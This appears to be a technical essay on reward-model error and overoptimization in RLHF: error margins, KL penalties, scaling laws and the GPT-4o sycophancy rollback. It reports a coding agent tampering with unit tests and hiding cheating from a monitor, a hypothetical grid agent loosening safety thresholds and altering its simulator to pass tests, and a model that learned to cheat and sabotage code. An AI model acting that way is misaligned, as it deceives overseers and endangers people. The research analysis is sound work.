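The reward-error margin is the largest reward error, in a stated measure of size, for which a policy is still guaranteed to be no worse than a stated baseline. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and take the reference policy as the baseline. Then

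$$M=\sup\{\varepsilon:\; J^*(\pi)\ge J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{for every error with}\ \|e\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The optimization margin is how much further developers can optimize a policy, in nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, before its true reward peaks or before it falls back to the reference policy's level. It resembles the factor by which a designer can still raise the gain $k$ of a feedback loop.

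The reward-error margin keeps the policy fixed and varies the error, while the optimization margin keeps the reward model fixed and varies the policy. The reward-error margin depends only on the scores and the two policies, so in principle a developer can compute it without knowing the true reward. Finding the optimization margin requires measuring the true reward or something close to it.

A small example shows both. Suppose 90 percent of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are ordinary, with a score and true reward of 0. Nearly all the rest are good, with a score and true reward of 1. One answer in a million is odd, with a true reward of −1 but a mistaken score of 2. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.10. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives the following.

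| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.154 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.0884 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 10.1 | 1.73 | −0.46 |

True reward peaks at 2.2 nats and falls back to the reference policy's level at 6.8. A policy trained at $\beta=0.25$ therefore has an optimization margin of about 0.65 nats before true reward peaks and 5.2 nats before it loses all its gain. The average score rises from each row of the table to the next, so it can't be used to locate either point.

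### How far behavior can jump

At the KL-penalized optimum, an error $e$ in the reward for one response shifts that response's log-odds by $e/\beta$, so the same error changes the policy more when $\beta$ is smaller. The error of 3 on the odd answer adds 12 to its log-odds at $\beta=0.25$ and 37.5 at $\beta=0.08$.

With no penalty, the gain is infinite. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes this case. It treats writing as a sequence of choices in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, and it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per token. The optimal value of a token is the total discounted reward from choosing it and continuing as well as possible. If two reward functions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their optimal values never differ by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the largest gap $\Delta$ between the values can't exceed $\varepsilon$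 from the current step plus $\gamma\Delta$ from all later ones. The optimal values are therefore Lipschitz continuous in the reward, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the reward.

The best token has no such stability. If two tokens tie for best and the policy picks one, adding any positive amount to the other's value makes the policy switch to it completely. To prove that a small change in the reward can have this effect, Xu raises the optimal value of the second token by $\varepsilon$ and works backward to a reward function that produces the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. If the policy instead divides the probability evenly among $m$ tied tokens, a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of the probability still moves to the raised token, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

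A bonus for randomness removes the jump. If training also rewards the policy's entropy, with weight $\alpha$, the best policy gives every token some probability and favors those with higher values. The fraction of probability that moves is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)} .$$

When the reward model scores a response as a whole, $\gamma$ is zero. A KL penalty then gives the same bound with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, because the reference policy only adds a fixed amount to each response's log-probability. Xu points out that, in exchange for this stability, the policy puts some of its probability on answers it rates below the best.

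Xu also uses the theorem to explain observed failures, but this argument is weaker. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, a coding agent learned to tamper with unit tests. When the experimenters penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the agent passed more tests honestly, but a monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained. Xu interprets this as an abrupt change of strategy of the kind the theorem predicts. But the theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes in reward, and Xu grants that the size of this change is unknown. Comparing two finished policies also can't show whether behavior changed discontinuously or just rapidly.

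### Why a jump need not be a loss

When two answers tie, switching between them costs nothing, and a similar argument covers answers that nearly tie. Suppose the reward model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any response. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy, let $\pi_r$ be the policy with the highest average score, and let $\pi$ be any other policy. Then

$$J^*(\pi_r)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_r)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J_r(\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J^*(\pi)-2\varepsilon .$$

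The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\pi_r$ has the highest average score. So the optimized policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than either the best policy or the reference policy. The bound can't be tightened. If one answer has a true reward of $2\varepsilon$ and a score of $\varepsilon$, and another has a true reward of 0 and a score slightly above $\varepsilon$, the optimizer picks the second and loses $2\varepsilon$. If the reward model instead scores individual tokens, with an error of up to $\varepsilon$ per token, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

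The same rule applies to best-of-N, since the response it keeps is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best of the $N$ sampled. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the method's losses that also grows with the reward model's largest error.

The bound of $2\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $\beta$, so a reward model that is nearly right on every response gives a policy that is nearly as good as possible, however hard the developer optimizes. In Doyle's counterexample, a gain error of a fraction of a percent can make the cost infinite. Reward training has no equivalent of this when error is measured by its largest value on any response.

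### Errors outside the training data

Real reward models have no such limit on their error. Laidlaw and colleagues reject it as a description of reward hacking because, in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the true reward is short commutes. Average speed is a good proxy while everyone drives normally. When the autonomous cars optimized for it, they blocked the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop forever on a ramp, so ordinary driving data would not have exposed the flaw.

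A designer also can't rely on finding an imperfect proxy that is always safe to increase. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation, so when all randomized policies are allowed, some change of policy will raise the proxy and lower the true reward unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. A useful margin therefore has to restrict the proxy's errors, the policies allowed, or both.

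Developers can estimate a reward model's average error on data like its training data. In the three-answer example, the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.003, because the error of 3 occurs in one answer in a million. If the odd answer were a million times rarer, the root-mean-square error would be 0.000003, but a policy trained with no penalty would still give that answer every time and earn a true reward of −1. So no level of average accuracy rules out this failure for every set of training data.

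For a fixed set of training data, a low enough average error does limit the loss. If the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $p$ and the root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$, and the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. But this guarantee is of little use for text, because $p$ is so small. A 100-token answer in which each token had a one-in-ten chance has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so the average error would have to be below about $10^{-50}$ for the bound to be useful.

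Fluri and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of this danger in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, they measure the damage as normalized regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. In the three-answer example, normalized regret is 0.45 for the reference policy, 0.07 for the policy at $\beta=0.25$ and 0.73 for the policy at $\beta=0.08$. The measure ranks the policies correctly, but training does harm only when it raises regret above the reference policy's 0.45, so turning a bound on normalized regret into a reward-error margin also requires knowing the reference policy's regret.

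A reward model can generalize to rare responses if its form is restricted enough. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a coverage coefficient $D$. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, the paper divides the gap between them on a single response by their root-mean-square gap over the reference policy's responses. $D$ is the largest possible value of this ratio. If rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ features, a suitable reference policy can keep $D^2$ roughly proportional to $d$, and then accuracy on ordinary responses carries over to unusual ones. In the three-answer example, the true and learned rewards differ by 3 on the odd answer and by 0.003 on average, so $D$ is at least 1,000. The amount of data sufficient in the paper's analysis includes a term proportional to $D^2/\beta^2$, so halving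 $\beta$ quadruples that term.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make the bound depend on how far the policy has actually moved. The average reward error on the policy's own responses is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error on the training distribution}.$$

Here $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in training. If the policy can produce a response that had zero probability in training, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. Tang and colleagues call $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ an amplification factor. In the three-answer example, it is 2.8 at $\beta=0.25$ and 728 at $\beta=0.08$, so the bound on the average error rises from 0.008 to 2.19. At $\beta=0.08$, the actual gap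 between average score and average true reward is also 2.19.

A similar calculation gives the reward-error margin. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in average score over the reference policy. Its gain in true reward is

$$G-\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\,e(y).$$

If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the worst case is an error of $+\varepsilon$ on every response that has become more likely and $-\varepsilon$ on every response that has become less likely. The margin is therefore $G/\sum|\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}|$. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a margin of $G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The policies in the three-answer example have these margins:

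| $\beta$ | Average true reward | Margin, for the largest error | Margin, for the root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.154 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| 0.0884 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.0030 |
| 0.08 | −0.46 | 0.90 | 0.0022 |

Harder optimization nearly doubles the margin against the largest error, but cuts the margin against the root-mean-square error by a factor of more than 130. The increase in the first margin doesn't help, because the margin stays far below the actual largest error of 3. The second margin starts at about a hundred times the actual root-mean-square error of 0.003 and falls to that level just as the policy loses its gain over the reference policy. These two points coincide so closely only because the odd answer is almost the worst possible place for an error. If the same root-mean-square error were spread over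 ordinary answers, the policy would do better than the margin guarantees.

The margin against the largest error can fall instead of growing if the policy gives up common, good answers for rare ones that score barely higher. So whether hard optimization destroys a policy's margin depends on how one measures the error. Here, the margin collapses under the measure that a developer can most easily check.

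### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer can read a loop's margins off one measured curve because the plant is linear, so its response to a sine wave at each frequency determines its response to any other input. A language model has no equivalent curve. The effect of a training step depends on the current weights, and a policy's responses to a thousand prompts don't determine its response to the next one. The margins in the table were easy to calculate because the example has only three kinds of answer.

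The failures also differ. An unstable loop leaves its operating point on its own, but a policy whose true reward has fallen below the reference policy's stays where it is when training stops, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The policy's margin therefore measures the distance to a break-even point, so unlike a loop's gain margin, it depends on which baseline the developer chooses.

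Ordinary reward training also lacks the feedback path behind Doyle's counterexample, which runs from the controller's commands to the estimation error. The policy's responses don't change the reward model, so an error passes through the gain of $1/\beta$ only once. That changes if developers retrain the reward model on the policy's output.

The most important difference is that in reward training the optimizer determines which errors matter. If an aircraft's control surfaces are 5 percent more effective than the model assumes, that is true under any controller. The odd answer's score is also wrong under every policy, but the error is harmless until training makes the answer common, and training does so because the score is too high. A closer parallel in control than Doyle's plant is a regulator with a very high gain, which makes the loop active at frequencies where the plant model is poor,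 much as a low $\beta$ leads a policy to produce responses on which the reward model is poor. Even there, raising the gain doesn't favor the frequencies where the model is too optimistic.

### The case for control theory and the sensor objection

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. In Perrier's account, red teaming and other empirical tests provide evidence about particular models under particular conditions, but no guarantees beyond them. Control theory has tools for partial knowledge, including robust control for bounded model error and stochastic control for noise. Perrier also proposes sorting controls into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, to analyze how a control in one layer affects the others.

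Perrier considers the objection that any formal objective invites gaming, and replies that every method based on optimization has this problem. Control, Perrier argues, at least has minimax and game-theoretic techniques that can account for attempts to exploit the objective. This is fair, but those techniques need a description of the possible errors, which is hard to get for a learned reward.

Perrier's worked example treats the weights $w$ of a language model as the state of a linear system, and a safety measurement such as a toxicity score as $c^Tw$ plus noise, with $c$ known. An LQR adjusts the weights, a Kalman filter estimates them from the score, and the separation principle makes the combination optimal on average. This is an LQG design, so it has no guaranteed margins. It also assumes away the error at issue, a mismatch between the score and the property people care about. If that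 property is $b^Tw$ instead of $c^Tw$, the controller can hold the score exactly on target while the property is off by $(b-c)^Tw$.

The blog post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) makes a more informal case about models that keep learning after deployment and might eventually improve themselves ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). It compares trying to give such a model perfect values at the outset to aiming a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Tiny errors at launch would grow into misses of millions of kilometers, but real spacecraft arrive because they measure their deviations and correct them with thrusters. On this view, developers should test a model at every round of self-improvement, pause it if necessary, and push it back toward its target. The post says this feedback loop would need sensors for misalignment, reliable ways to correct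 it, a definition of the target, and short delays.

One commenter answered that a controller is only as good as the feedback it receives. Engineers use control theory when they can measure the distance to the target but can only move the system through a limited actuator. With an AI model, developers can change every weight directly, so if they had a reliable measure of misalignment, they could train the model to reduce it. Without a reliable measure, a feedback loop drives the flawed measurement to its target, which is the problem they started with.

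For reward models this objection is largely right. A thermostat that reads three degrees too high leaves the house three degrees too cold, however well an engineer tunes the furnace controller, and a more aggressive controller only reaches the wrong temperature faster. The post suggests that observability is almost total in principle, since people can inspect all of a model's weights and activations, but it concedes that using this access would probably take major advances in interpretability. Until then, nobody can use the weights to measure how well the model is aligned.

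But a good sensor is not sufficient, contrary to what the commenter implies. In Doyle's counterexample, the sensor is noisy but unbiased, and a slight error in the plant model can still make the loop unstable.

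## How true quality changes as optimization increases

Finding a policy's optimization margin requires measuring its true reward at many levels of optimization, which takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Later experiments have mostly copied this design.

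### The first curves

Gao and colleagues treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using either best-of-N or PPO with no KL penalty. Because the gold model can score any response, they could plot the true reward throughout optimization.

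With both methods, true reward rose and then fell. Let $D$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}=D\,(a-bD),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=D\,(a-b\log D),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-N curve has slope $a-2bD$, so it peaks at $D=a/2b$. The gain is back to zero at $D=a/b$, which is twice as far in $D$ and therefore 4 times as far in KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a-b-b\log D$, so it peaks at $\log D=a/b-1$ and returns to zero at $\log D=a/b$. That is a factor of $e$ in $D$ and $e^2$, or about 7.4, in KL divergence. Neither ratio depends on $a$ or $b$. The same algebra gives the fraction of the peak gain that remains at other distances:

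| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are flat near the peak. A developer who stops at half the peak's KL divergence gives up less than a tenth of the gain and leaves room for error in estimating where the peak is.

Nats are a poor guide to effort, so the larger ratio doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer. If best-of-N peaks at 100 samples per prompt, or 3.6 nats, the whole gain is lost only at about 5 million samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. $D$ therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and a run loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to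 reach the peak.

This optimization margin holds only as far as the fitted curve does. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. But a 10-nat run reaches the break-even point only if true reward peaks at 2.5 nats or earlier. For a better reward model, whose peak comes later, the break-even point is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and they note that it can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

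Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while in reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed. The reinforcement learning peak is at $\exp(2(a/b-1))$ nats, so it is sensitive to $b$. With $a$ fixed, a 20% fall in $b$ that raises $a/b$ from 2 to 2.5 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and increases the gain there by about a third. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to extremal errors rather than ordinary noise.

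Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments covered only two policy sizes.

A margin measured in nats for one optimization method doesn't apply to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, because KL divergence measures every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither the learned reward nor the true one. The methods look more alike when true quality is plotted against the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

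The shape of the curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and defines the true reward as how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers. The reinforcement learning formula still fits, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

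The gold model only approximates human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Their reward models also share the gold model's architecture. If they share some of its mistakes, the measured decline is smaller than the one people would see.

### How much optimization the data can support

The amount of preference data should also affect where the peak is. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised true reward and reduced the decline, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

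$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The base policy chooses among the suitable answers knowing nothing about their rewards. The optimized policy also sees the results of $M$ comparisons. Its average gain over the base policy is then at most

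$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The limit from $K$ comes from a standard inequality. The average of any function $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Let $f$ be $t$ times the reward's distance above its mean, for some positive $t$. Under the base policy the reward is normal, so the logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and

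$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-N with a perfect reward model comes close to this limit. The best of 100 normal draws averages $2.5\sigma$ above the mean, and the limit is $2.7\sigma$ at the corresponding $K$ of 3.6 nats.

The number of comparisons $M$ limits true quality because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response in the data, where on average at most $2pM$ responses are suitable. The highest of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the term $\log(1+2pM)$.

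Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach these limits. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. With noisy labels, they rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The gain follows the same kind of formula, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. For large $M$, the new logarithm is about half as large, so the achievable gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit.

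In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the true reward. For each of 1,000 prompts, they collected 600 responses from a small Qwen3 model and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using more prompts to get more comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

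One method was best-of-N, with $N$ up to 8,192. The other, which they call tilting, reweights the same 8,192 responses using the formula for the KL-penalized optimum. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward at any level of optimization, then fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of a function of $M$. The table gives the share of variance that each function explains ($R^2$) under tilting. The last column gives the p-value from a test of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$.

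| Reward model | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 4B | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | 0.002 |

Growth like $\sqrt M$ or $M$ fits badly in every case. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. For the smallest reward model the two fit about equally well, and $\log M$ fits slightly better when the labels are noisy (the noise flips about a third of them). With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the 1.7B and 4B reward models. The two functions are hard to distinguish with ten values of $M$ because they have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000. If they are scaled to agree at both ends of that range, they differ by at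 most about 4 percent of the total rise.

Two features of the design make the results look better than they otherwise would. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, so the fits apply to a developer who knows exactly when to stop optimizing. And both methods choose among responses that the reference policy has already written instead of training a policy, so they can't reach the stranger responses that reinforcement learning might find. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores for the four prompts they examined were skewed toward low values. That mismatch apparently had little effect on the fit, though heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would be a more serious problem.

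### Why the budget should grow slowly

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Under this rule, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, adds only 6.2 to $\log M$. With $p=1$, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so the achievable gain grows by about 40 percent. Another factor of 500, to 150 million comparisons, would increase it by a further 22 percent. A smaller $p$ makes the early data more valuable, but the returns still diminish.

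Each 500-fold increase in $M$ also adds about 6.2 nats to the budget. In best-of-N, that means roughly 500 times as many samples, so the rule amounts to letting $N$ grow in proportion to $M$. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable supports only half as many extra nats, or 22 times as many samples. Their fits don't show which is right, because they fitted the peak's height, not its location.

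The theorem limits the gain in true reward, and that limit stops rising once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, but it also doesn't predict a decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, further optimization does no harm because the reward model scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's average true reward therefore equals its average score, and a larger budget can raise the best achievable score but not lower it.

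So true quality declines only if the reward model overrates responses that its training data barely cover. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how easily standard training produces such a model. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The training data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the third response has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, training raises its score without limit because no other comparison lowers it, and a policy that maximizes the score chooses this response, whose true reward is 0.

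If training stops at a large finite score and the reference policy rarely gives the third response, true reward rises and then falls, as in the earlier example with three kinds of answer. A reward model that scored responses at their expected value would have changed the third response's score only slightly after one comparison.

### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons often picks the wrong one, which suggests that data and model size are not all that matters. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes down which is better. They compared generative reward models that give only a verdict with ones that reason in writing first.

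Raychev and colleagues used creative writing as the task. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as the measure of quality. Its choices matched the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They used it to label data for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used those judges to train policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge chose one, and the online DPO algorithm made the chosen story more likely. The small judge did not change during training. Throughout training, the gold judge compared the policies' stories, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

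At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on held-out pairs of human-written stories. But policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 126-point lead means winning about two comparisons in three. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in five settings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more points between their peak and the end of training, 130 on average compared with 60 for the others.

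In one run, a 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge rose to a score of 803 and then fell to 501. The same policy finished at 542 when trained by an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which was far less accurate. In another experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with snapshots of a reasoning judge from different points in its training. The snapshot with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent.

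This fits the earlier calculation, in which a large loss was possible despite a tiny average error on ordinary responses. Held-out accuracy measures the judge's average performance on stories people wrote, while the policy's gain depends on the judge's errors on stories the policy learns to write. This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the training methods also differed. The verdict-only judges learned from labeled examples, and the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning.

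The gold judge is also a weak point. It gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the small judges, so it may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no better than chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated policy began with the same line. Few readers would count that as a peak in quality, so the policy may have been exploiting a preference shared by the small judge and the gold judge.

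Larger judges helped more reliably. For a 4B policy, the 14B verdict-only judge gave the best results, so a judge larger than the policy is still useful. Larger policies trained by reasoning judges peaked sooner, at around step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B one, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the larger policy peaked later than the smaller one, because it moved away from its starting point more slowly and both peaked at about the same distance.

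Harder optimization did not always reduce true quality. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the KL penalty by a factor of 50 with a verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Even with the weakest penalty, the policy had moved by less than 1 nat when the rating peaked, so those runs may never have come near a decline.

### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

In all these experiments the worst result is a policy that writes bad answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents that act in the world. Its example is a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes.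 This leaves the grid exposed to a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this much damage, since it would struggle to get a code change accepted.

They ask how much information a fixed reward function must contain for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely. As before, they measure harm on a scale between two baselines. At the upper end is $V_0$, the value people get from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or their wishes. Near the lower end is $v$, slightly above the average result of optimizing a reward unrelated to what people want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy reward $\hat r$ must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward $r^*$:

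$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The attainability $\alpha$ is the chance that an agent who knows its environment can achieve the single outcome that is easiest to achieve.

The KL term roughly reflects how many bits are needed to identify a safe outcome when safe outcomes are rare. But the agent may be unable to bring about that outcome, so the reward function also has to identify about $1/\alpha$ alternatives. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and an attainability $\alpha$ of one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits. The labels in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset carry at most 300,000 bits, one per comparison, though a reward model also has knowledge of human preferences from pretraining. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the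 coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the reward function might have to identify millions or billions of alternatives.

These figures depend heavily on an assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this is just as small, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If some broad group of good outcomes were almost always attainable, such as those where the grid keeps running with its safety thresholds intact, $\alpha$ would be close to 1 and the bound in the numerical example would be 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which a fixed objective would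 be dangerous, but doesn't establish that real objectives meet them.

Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. Suppose the agent maximizes the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and that some of those policies are better than others. Then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy reward and some strength of penalty give an average true reward above $V_0$. For example, when the penalty is very strong, lowering it slightly changes true reward in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward among the uninformed policies, so any proxy with a positive covariance helps at first. The law guarantees that an optimization margin exists, but not that it is big enough to be useful.

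A counterargument is that good qualities may stay correlated even under strong optimization. If two traits are normally distributed and imperfectly correlated, the person who ranks highest on one is rarely the person who ranks highest on the other. But that changes when a shared cause drives both traits, or when success in one helps with the other, as fame in sport can help someone enter politics. Language models may work like this. Kundu and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it roughly as harmless as training it on a long list of specific rules. If helpfulness and honesty have a common source in the model, optimizing for one could strengthen the other.

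The same mechanism can spread bad traits. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. Traits that are correlated across ordinary models may also stop being correlated at extreme scores. Gao and colleagues measured true reward at high scores and saw it fall, although their models were tiny by current standards. So the argument gives a reason to doubt that a decline is inevitable, but developers still have reason to check for one.

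### The GPT-4o rollback

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case from a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings and efforts to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

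Two days after the release, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In it, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

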